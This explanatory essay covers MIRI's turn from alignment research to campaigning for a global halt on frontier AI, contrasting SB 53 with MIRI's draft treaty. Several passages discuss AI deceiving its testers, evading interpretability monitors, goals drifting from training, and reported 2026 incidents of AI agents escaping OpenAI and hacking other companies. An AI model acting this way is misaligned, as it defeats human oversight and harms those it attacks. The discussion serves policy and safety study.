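# Halting AI Development Because No One Knows How to Make It Safe

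## What is the difference between not knowing how to make AI safe and not applying what is known?

A halt to AI development is a proposed stop to advances in the most capable AI systems. It would have no fixed end date, and governments would lift it only once stated conditions held. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that worked mainly on technical research until 2023, is one of the groups campaigning for a halt. Regulators of other technologies usually require companies to do things that engineers already know how to do, such as fitting brakes or inspecting reactors. MIRI holds that nobody knows how to make an AI system far more intelligent than humans safe, which would leave regulators with no adequate safety measure to require.

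Many other supporters of AI regulation have a different complaint. They think developers know a good deal about lowering the risks but don't apply much of what they know, because safety work takes time and competitors could get ahead. Both complaints lead people to ask governments for help and are easy to confuse, but they call for different laws.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In training, computers work through vast amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the output improves. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines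 the frontier by what systems can do and sets no such number, because the boundary keeps moving. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but abilities show up only afterwards. However, a fixed number in a statute goes out of date.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work about as well as people. No current system is a superintelligence, though some beat specialists on particular tests.

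Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including in situations unlike its training. Much of the difficulty lies in those situations, because a developer can see a model behave well in ten thousand tests and still not know what it would do in circumstances unlike any of them.

A safety practice is something a developer can do now to lower risk. Developers test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They attack their own safeguards to find weak points, which is called red-teaming. They guard the model's weights against theft, since anyone who has the weights can run the model. They filter requests and answers and watch for misuse. Some also let staff anonymously report breaches of safety policy.

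### Two reasons to want a law

The adoption gap is the claim that useful safety practices are known but developers do not apply them fully. The best measurements of it come from the safety frameworks that twelve companies have published, which describe how they will find and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. The paper also calculated that a company matching the highest score on each criterion would get 54%. A company at the median could therefore reach 54% without inventing anything, by adopting commitments that other companies have already written down.

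These grades are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. There is also little evidence to check the grades against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes risk management as highly variable across the leading companies and finds a gap in the evidence on how far they keep their voluntary commitments.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives the bluntest version of the adoption-gap view, which is that best practices exist and nobody applies or enforces them. One of its examples is screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, a fairly cheap measure that has many advocates but is still not mandatory. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who used to think that dealing with misaligned AI would take deep new insights. He now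 thinks there is "a list of 40 things", none of which seems that hard, that would probably remove most of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will do. The essay's author does advocacy for a living and tells readers to discount for that. On this view, the law should make every developer do what the best developers already do, and then perhaps somewhat more.

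The claim of a knowledge gap is that no one yet knows a method sufficient to make superintelligent AI safe. If that is right, superintelligence would be unsafe even if developers fully complied with every existing practice. MIRI (2024), in its strategy update, therefore calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's state of knowledge has "drastically changed". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including regulators and any international standards body. If they are right, inspectors would have no adequate safety standard to enforce, because no one could write one.

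The framework scores also lend this view some support. The median score was 6% on measures against loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The companies mostly offered research plans, so a company that lagged behind would find little to copy from the leaders. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety but gave no road map, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches.

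Stelling and colleagues suggest that a lack of known methods and a failure to apply them show up differently in their data on twelve companies. On risk governance (risk officers, audit, board oversight), a hypothetical company combining the best practices of all twelve would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have done these things for decades, so the problem is probably adoption. On risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and measuring whether a model exceeds it, even the hypothetical company would score only 39%, and this may be because mature methods do not exist. The researchers offer this as one interpretation. The low score could also mean that all twelve companies have neglected the same parts of risk analysis.

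A single question separates the two views. *If every developer applied every known practice tomorrow, would it be safe to go on to superintelligence?*

Someone who thinks today's methods would make AI safe if every developer applied them sees the adoption gap as the whole problem, and should want enforcement. Someone who thinks those methods would fall short accepts that there is a knowledge gap. So does someone who thinks they might be enough but that nobody can tell, because the knowledge gap concerns what people know. It would exist even if the methods happened to be enough, as long as no one could show it beforehand. A person who thinks the methods would fall short doesn't have to support a halt, and might prefer more research or much stricter rules, but can't expect enforcing current best practice to be enough.

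### A safety-plan law and a training ban

Two texts from late 2025, SB 53 and the MIRI draft treaty, show what each view looks like as law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). No government has adopted the draft treaty.

SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, what they do if it does, how they secure the weights, and how they manage risk from models they use only in-house. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

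The law assumes that developers can recognise a dangerous model and have countermeasures worth documenting. The legislature's findings nearly define the adoption gap. They state that the major developers have already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. The law binds companies, and it succeeds if they publish and follow their plans and the state learns promptly when something goes wrong.

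The law does not tell companies what a good plan contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Amendments had already removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So if a company's framework promises research to address the risk of losing control, the company seems to comply by doing that research. A tougher law of the same type could demand audits and minimum standards, as people who stress the adoption gap often want, but those standards would still have to be based on what somebody knows how to do.

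By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one at which SB 53's duties begin. The treaty would outlaw repeating the run that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models.

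The treaty is meant to cover every country. The United States and China would lead a coalition, bring in as many other states as they could, and put export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures on holdouts. The authors think the halt has to be worldwide because they estimate that an American halt alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The treaty succeeds if nobody builds superintelligence before certain exit conditions hold, which are things people must know or have in place before the halt ends. The conditions they suggest include an alignment field that has been solving its problems for years and an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence.

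The ban assumes that computation is a fair proxy for danger and that inspectors can find the world's AI chips, though it assumes nothing about how to align an AI. The first assumption is shaky, as Scher and colleagues partly admit. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low. The proxy also becomes less reliable over time because, by the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate (3⁴ = 81), a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, which is probably its least welcome provision and one that Scher and colleagues say they regret.

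Neither law could replace the other. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still train a superintelligence, and under the treaty companies could keep selling existing models with poor safeguards against misuse.

### Why many people hold both views

The two gaps can exist together, and many people in the field think they do. The CeSIA essay argues that known practices go unused, but it also concedes that no one robustly knows how to align a superintelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states both that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that the science does not adequately cover some severe risks. Its contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as critics of those companies, so neither claim is held only by the companies or only by their critics.

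The same agenda shows that the balance between missing knowledge and unapplied knowledge varies by risk. For AI-generated child abuse imagery, it rates the science as comparatively mature and lists the main constraint as standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. For loss of control, it lists needs that researchers cannot yet meet reliably, such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

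The balance between the two also depends on the system. A person can think that known practices, fully applied, would make today's models acceptably safe but would fail on a superintelligence. Even Scher and colleagues describe current applications as safe and want people to keep them. The field is divided over how far methods that work on present models will carry over to much more capable ones, and people can still disagree about that when they agree on every fact about present models.

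The two views overlap more in practical politics than their conclusions suggest. The draft treaty comes with a staged path that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures rather than a ban. Rules on incident reporting and outside testing would also produce evidence both sides need about whether existing methods are starting to fail.

### Halt, pause and conditional pause

Campaigners and journalists use "pause" to mean several different things. A *halt*, as defined above, lasts until its exit conditions are met, however long that takes. It is not a permanent ban, and MIRI writes that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. If governments are not ready for a halt, MIRI's fallback is to build an *off switch*, meaning the legal and technical ability to stop frontier development, before anyone decides to use it.

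A *pause* is short, or covers only some developers, or has a fixed term. The Future of Life Institute proposed one in a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. A fixed term fits the knowledge gap badly, because it can end without anyone having learned anything. Many campaigners say "pause" when they mean an open-ended stop, so it helps to check what would end the stop in a given proposal.

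A *conditional pause* is a commitment to stop only if a test shows danger, a safeguard is missing, or other developers stop too. Stelling and colleagues hold that safety frameworks should include one, so that a developer that cannot reach the required level of protection stops until it can. They found mostly discretionary wording, such as "may consider". They also note that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments from version 3 of its policy and explained the change publicly at length.

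Conditional pauses make it harder to separate not knowing how to make AI safe from not applying what is known, because stopping when safeguards fall short is itself a known practice. If no one knows how to make superintelligence safe, and every developer applied this practice strictly, they would all stop before reaching it. Getting developers to apply what is known would then lead to something very like a halt. How closely it resembled one would depend on who judges the safeguards and on whether developers have to prove safety or regulators have to prove danger.

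## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turn from technical research to campaigning for a halt?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in its January 2024 strategy update that Yudkowsky then looked into that assumption for the first time and concluded that he had been completely wrong. Around 2003, MIRI moved to working on what people now call alignment.

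From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. In 2013 it turned to a research programme called Agent Foundations. Standard theories of decision-making treat the decision-maker as outside the world, picking the action with the best results. A real AI would be a program inside the world it reasons about, where it might rewrite its own code or meet copies of itself. MIRI's researchers wanted mathematics that covered this case because, without it, they doubted that anyone could state precisely what an aligned AI would be.

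Between 2017 and 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into new projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Outsiders can't easily check that verdict because MIRI kept most of the results private, and one small nonprofit's failure is weak evidence about what a whole field could do. MIRI was also pessimistic because it thought most alignment researchers were studying side issues or assuming away the hard part.

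### Two years without a plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better to do. It continued its existing research on a smaller scale and wrote up many of its background views, partly through long written debates with other researchers. In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed advanced AI in an invited group chat, and most of the participants are anonymous in the published transcript. Later that year he debated Richard Ngo on how hard alignment is, and Paul Christiano on whether AI abilities would grow steadily or jump. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

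On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes it as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. He opened by saying that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance adds about one unit, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Someone who shared his despair would therefore still have a reason to do useful work. Yudkowsky also warned readers against reckless schemes, which he thought would lower the odds further.

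The joke was mainly the announcement that MIRI was adopting a strategy of dying with dignity, which it never did. Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then adds that it is also a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. He leaves readers to decide which is true. His pessimism seems to have been sincere, since he had written much the same a few months earlier without joking, and MIRI quoted those earlier words in its 2024 update as a fair sample of its views. It is harder to tell whether he literally thought survival was unattainable.

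### What changed in 2023

MIRI lost faith in technical work too early for that alone to explain its change of strategy. Soares had given up on the main programme by the end of 2020, but MIRI did not turn to governments for more than two years afterwards. Bourgon explains that getting countries to agree to a halt, and then enforcing it, was so obviously difficult that until recently MIRI had much more hope in some technical solution, even though it could see little progress.

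MIRI was comparing two plans that it thought would probably fail. It published no odds for either, but invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. If the chance of a technical solution in time fell from 5% to 2% while the chance of an effective agreement stayed at 1%, research would still be the better choice. If the technical chance then fell to 1% and the political chance rose to 3%, campaigning would become the better choice, although it would still very probably fail. This is consistent with Bourgon's account, in which policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

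In 2023 both estimates changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. Those staff became more worried that developers could build a dangerous system with few or no further advances in method. This made technical research look less promising, because researchers might have less time.

The political route looked better to MIRI because people outside the field reacted more sensibly than it had predicted. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March *TIME* published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter that the article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week and led to some worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI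 researchers, began to warn about the dangers in public. Then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with hundreds of scientists and other public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

This is good evidence that people had started to pay attention, but much weaker evidence that governments would agree to stop. Page views don't show agreement, and the one-sentence statement did not mention a halt, which is presumably one reason company heads could sign it. MIRI argued that even if policymakers rejected a halt now, early groundwork could matter later, for example after a serious AI disaster that humanity survived.

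In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how probable they thought doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. Because the forum came so late in the year, it probably confirmed the new strategy more than it caused it. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, still described MIRI to the senators as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI made the decision in 2023 but announced it in January 2024, which is why its later texts sometimes date the change to 2024.

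### How much depended on time

MIRI's argument for a halt, rather than for more research, depends on the claim that nobody will close the knowledge gap in time, and so on how soon superintelligence might arrive. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. A majority said less than ten.

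These are the guesses of a few people who had chosen to work at MIRI, so they are better evidence about its reasoning than about AI, but the conclusion depends on them. In the discussion under the update, a staff member wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time". They also wrote that some colleagues were considerably more optimistic about alignment than Soares.

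Another reason Soares and Yudkowsky did not put their hope in ordinary research, even with more time, was that they thought humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to make humans smarter first, for instance by running a person's brain as a computer program, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Bourgon presents this as their own view and says that hopes for alignment research varied among the staff. When readers asked whether MIRI would fund work on human enhancement, someone on its side replied that it would more likely encourage others to do it.

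### Three objectives and one published dissent

The update set out three objectives. On policy, MIRI wanted to make an international halt more likely. The halt would last until people knew more and could keep smarter-than-human AI away from malicious or careless users. On communications, MIRI would explain its view of the situation to a broad audience. It would also keep investing in research, including alignment research, though it had grown more pessimistic that this would produce results unless a policy success gave researchers more time.

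MIRI's top priority was policy, and its communications work was largely meant to support that. Research would probably come third. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, and US tax law limits how much it can lobby, so it planned to work closely with groups that had more freedom to campaign.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with this ranking, and MIRI published the disagreement in a footnote to the update. Thiergart accepted that policy and communications work could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better than others at research and should hire more people for experimental work. The research would shift towards technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. Thiergart wanted MIRI to bring evidence to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and had less faith in philosophical arguments addressed to the public. Thiergart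 also expected more from persuading companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

This dissent falls somewhere between missing knowledge and unapplied knowledge. Thiergart thought a regulator could not yet write good safety standards because nobody had worked out a scientifically sound way to regulate by measurement. But Thiergart also thought researchers could make progress on that problem in a year or two, and so saw it as a reason to do research. Events have partly supported the caution about regulation. Almost three years later, no government has adopted a halt, and even SB 53 sets no specific safety standards.

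### Objections from MIRI's own readers

The update appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers had followed MIRI for years, and several of them thought MIRI had given up too soon. One estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, many of them with the same intellectual background, and thought the failure of so few people was poor evidence that the problem was hopeless. A field can look stuck because everyone in it shares a wrong idea, and then progress quickly once someone abandons that idea. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, and made little headway until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search.

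That argument shows that a breakthrough is possible, which counts against anyone who claims to know that the gap will stay open. But it doesn't show that a breakthrough is likely within nine years, and a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence can't plan on someone having a year like Einstein's.

Another reader, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought it was repeating an old mistake. MIRI had once been too confident that it could solve alignment quickly, and now it seemed too confident about how hard alignment was. This reader put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about one half too, counting as doom any future that loses most of its potential value. The reader considered the combined risk of about 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) more than enough to justify something like a pause, so someone can reject MIRI's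 confidence about alignment and still support its main demand.

A related worry was that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and the next few years then brought progress, or something most people couldn't distinguish from progress, people would take its other warnings less seriously too. The answer from MIRI's side was that if it turned out to be wrong about how hard alignment was, people should trust it less on other things and listen more to whoever had been right.

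The angriest complaint was that by giving up, MIRI had demoralised many young, motivated people who might have solved the problem. The commenter wrote that convincing people a route is closed is an excellent way to close it. Another commenter replied that this could be a good thing if the route really is closed, and that people should do what they think works, not something they think is futile to trick others into trying. The second commenter had also found MIRI's decision demoralising, but intended to keep working anyway.

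The reply defends MIRI's honesty well but is weaker as an answer to the complaint, which was about harm. If alignment is solvable in time, honest but mistaken pessimism could still have deprived the field of some of the people it needed. Neither commenter offered evidence on how many researchers left or never started, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### From alignment research to treaty design

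In May 2024 MIRI published a communications plan under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI wrote that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would stop misaligned superhuman systems from destroying humanity. It recognised that policymakers mostly work by compromise, and feared that compromise would leave any law too weak to help. MIRI therefore wanted politicians to understand the danger for themselves, which makes speaking plainly to the public more useful than negotiating the details of legislation.

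The plan also described MIRI's new preference for research on technical governance, meaning the technical side of rules and treaties. A month earlier MIRI had begun hiring for a Technical Governance Team, which then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Stewart listed its tasks as finding the limits of companies' voluntary safety policies, working on amendments or alternative standards, answering consultations from the US standards agency NIST, the EU and the UN, and advising policymakers. MIRI kept its ranking of priorities, but its remaining research now included much of what Thiergart had asked for in the dissent.

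MIRI's alignment research shrank quickly. In January 2024 MIRI was still supporting its Agent Foundations team but had not tried to expand it. In June it announced that the team was leaving and that its members would continue as independent researchers. By the end of the following year, MIRI (2025) was telling donors that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, which omits the early years when MIRI was trying to speed up AI. All the research papers in its June 2026 newsletter came from the Technical Governance Team.

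That team set out in a paper the argument that the campaign's founders had mostly made in essays and interviews. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Governments could leave things roughly as they are, with light regulation. The United States could run a national project to try to reach advanced AI first. Rival countries could hold one another back with threats and sabotage. Or countries could build an off switch together and then use it to halt development. The team judged that every path except the last carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That judgement depends on MIRI's view of alignment, and a reader who thought a national project had a good chance of aligning its systems would rank the four differently. The draft treaty followed later in 2025, to show that a halt was technically possible.

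### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's biggest effort of 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. When donors asked what they could expect from MIRI's next plans, a reply under its fundraising appeal warned that its record was a poor guide, because it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before. The one exception the reply gave was the book, which showed that MIRI could succeed at something new.

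On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They recall that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio praised the book, and that Brad Sherman, a member of Congress, held it up in the chamber. Most of their account is about AI systems. Programmers handed AI tasks that took hours. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April it started a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, soon got onto the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. At the end of July OpenAI gave what the three call a partly candid account, and in August outside investigators showed that the events had been much worse than OpenAI had described.

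None of those systems was a superintelligence, and a containment failure at one company could come from carelessness as easily as from ignorance. But the incidents gave MIRI real examples to cite, whereas in 2023 it had to ask people to worry about systems that did not yet exist.

Its tone has not softened. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. The 2023 poll asked about the arrival of AGI, so its figure isn't directly comparable with his estimate.

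MIRI has since broadened its methods. *Announcing* (2026), its June newsletter, introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will read the rest. MIRI also published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. Because a halt without China would achieve little, MIRI keeps a memo of Chinese officials' statements. It reads them as showing a consistent willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, though agreeing to a halt would be a much bigger step than discussing governance.

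The political results so far are mixed. In April 2026, more than two years after Schumer's question had encouraged Bourgon, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the existential threat from AI and said the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of it. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. MIRI urged its readers to use the moment to ask their representatives for a halt, though Anthropic had endorsed something closer to MIRI's fallback, the off switch, and only for a temporary stop.

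By the autumn more than a thousand AI company employees and several chief executives had called for a possible slowdown, and MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. In November it launched an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, with plans for cinema adverts and for posters in New York. Bourgon said the public had never agreed to the risks AI companies were running. In *rcc's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the film advert would persuade anyone new. rcc objected that the advert never defines superintelligence and appeals to the fear of extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another user thought the advert was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

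## What do advocates of a halt say is unknown?

MIRI's longer texts give the explanation that rcc found missing from the advert. Much of *The Problem*, an introduction from February 2025, follows *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than thirty difficulties that Yudkowsky first posted in June 2022. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the case to a wider public and has a long online supplement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, think the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom.

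MIRI's standard for success is lower than people often assume. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's supplement, defines the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would even accept a powerful AI that did one vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the alignment problem is impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most of them used a function called a sigmoid, which passed training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with a simpler function, max(x, 0), which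 keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Yudkowsky expects developers to build the first dangerous AI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody yet knows the simple ideas that work.

### Nobody chooses the goals

Training begins with a loss function, a formula that measures how far a model's output is from the target. An algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers choose the formula, the data and the algorithm, but nobody chooses what the finished weights will do. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

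MIRI uses "goal" to mean a pattern of behaviour, not a feeling. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense because it keeps looking for a way to win whatever its opponent does. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals because long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles, and only a system that keeps finding ways around them will finish.

*Outer alignment* means picking the right goal to train for, and *inner alignment* means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, since a developer who can't instil a chosen goal gains little by choosing a good one.

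Suppose training produces one model that aims to help its users and another that aims to get high ratings from them. If both give the same answers throughout training, they get the same score, so the training algorithm does not favour the helpful one. False beliefs are easier to correct, because a model that is wrong about the world makes wrong predictions, and training penalises those. Yudkowsky concludes that once AI systems become very capable, their abilities will carry over to new situations better than their good behaviour will.

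His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but that did not become people's goal. They evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. They also invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

Kraus, in a review of the book for *Lawfare*, points out that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can stop training, check progress, add clever test cases and change course. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply, answering that evolution is the only known case in which an optimising process produced a general intelligence. That makes evolution relevant, but a single case can show only that goals may drift from the training target, not how often they will.

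Language models provide some evidence against the advocates' view. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a LessWrong post by a sympathetic critic, says that people once expected it to be very hard to explain human values to an AI, yet language models seem to understand them rather well. MIRI answers that a model can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. Both points seem right, but neither establishes what a much more capable model would do with its understanding.

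### The weights do not reveal the goals

Developers can read out every number in a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares developing a model to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, in the book's supplement, contrasts these models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what each number meant, because they had put it there for a reason.

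Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside an AI model mean. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration in late 2024 by Transluce, an independent research lab. Language models at the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Activations are numbers a model computes as it works, and the researchers had recorded which kinds of text most strongly triggered each one in a small model. When they asked the model to compare 9.9 with 9.11, some of the strongest activations were linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

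Yudkowsky applauded because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thinking so directly. But he noted that a programmer could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. Those figures differ by a factor of 100, so nobody seems to have a good way to measure how far the field has to go.

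Specialists largely agree that they can't yet interpret the inner workings of AI models well. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had solved this problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it wasn't true.

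They disagree more about how much reading would be enough. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other techniques, should help people muddle through. That is roughly 81% of the concepts in use (0.9 × 0.9), which could expose many ordinary faults but would be less reassuring if a model were hiding one particular plan.

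Even if researchers could read an AI's thoughts perfectly, they would still need to know how to fix the problems they found. Yudkowsky argues that if they found a moderately capable AI planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. Training the model until the plan disappeared might not help, because training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards bad thoughts it can't detect as well as better thoughts.

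### Good behaviour in tests may not carry over

If nobody can choose or read a model's goals, developers have to judge it by its behaviour. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's supplement, argues that they can only do this safely before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the behaviour that matters comes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a country that tests Bob, a candidate for dictator, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his conduct reveals little about what he would do with an army.

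Developers could instead trick an AI into believing it has a chance to seize power, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this only tests an AI that is easy enough to fool. To apply the result to a more capable AI, developers would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they couldn't test that theory safely either.

Good evidence can still mislead when conditions change. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light, and the main early signs of this were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to let scientists rely on the theory because of Mercury would have been right, even though the decision would have looked absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a realistic regulator probably couldn't have told that the theory would fail.

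The analogy shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but many theories survive such a change. When readers discussed *The Problem* on LessWrong, they mainly disagreed about whether lessons learned in the old conditions would hold in the new ones. One commenter defended MIRI by imagining a city that raises a dragon. However much its keepers learn from the harmless baby, they must eventually apply those lessons to an adult that could burn the city down. The commenter argued that this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade.

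One critic agreed that developers couldn't avoid all risk, but thought this didn't show that their methods would probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic quoted Paul Christiano, who accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try but thinks people can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. On this view, earlier tests may be quite informative unless the AI is working against its developers. In that case, it will behave well until it can win, and the tests are nearly worthless.

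A commenter defending MIRI replied with a hypothetical example, using invented numbers, in which two dozen things change between an AI that can't take over and one that can. Developers notice early signs of twelve changes and think of six more in advance, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for. The commenter also doubted that even two-thirds of the developers' solutions would carry over, and thought two-thirds would not be enough.

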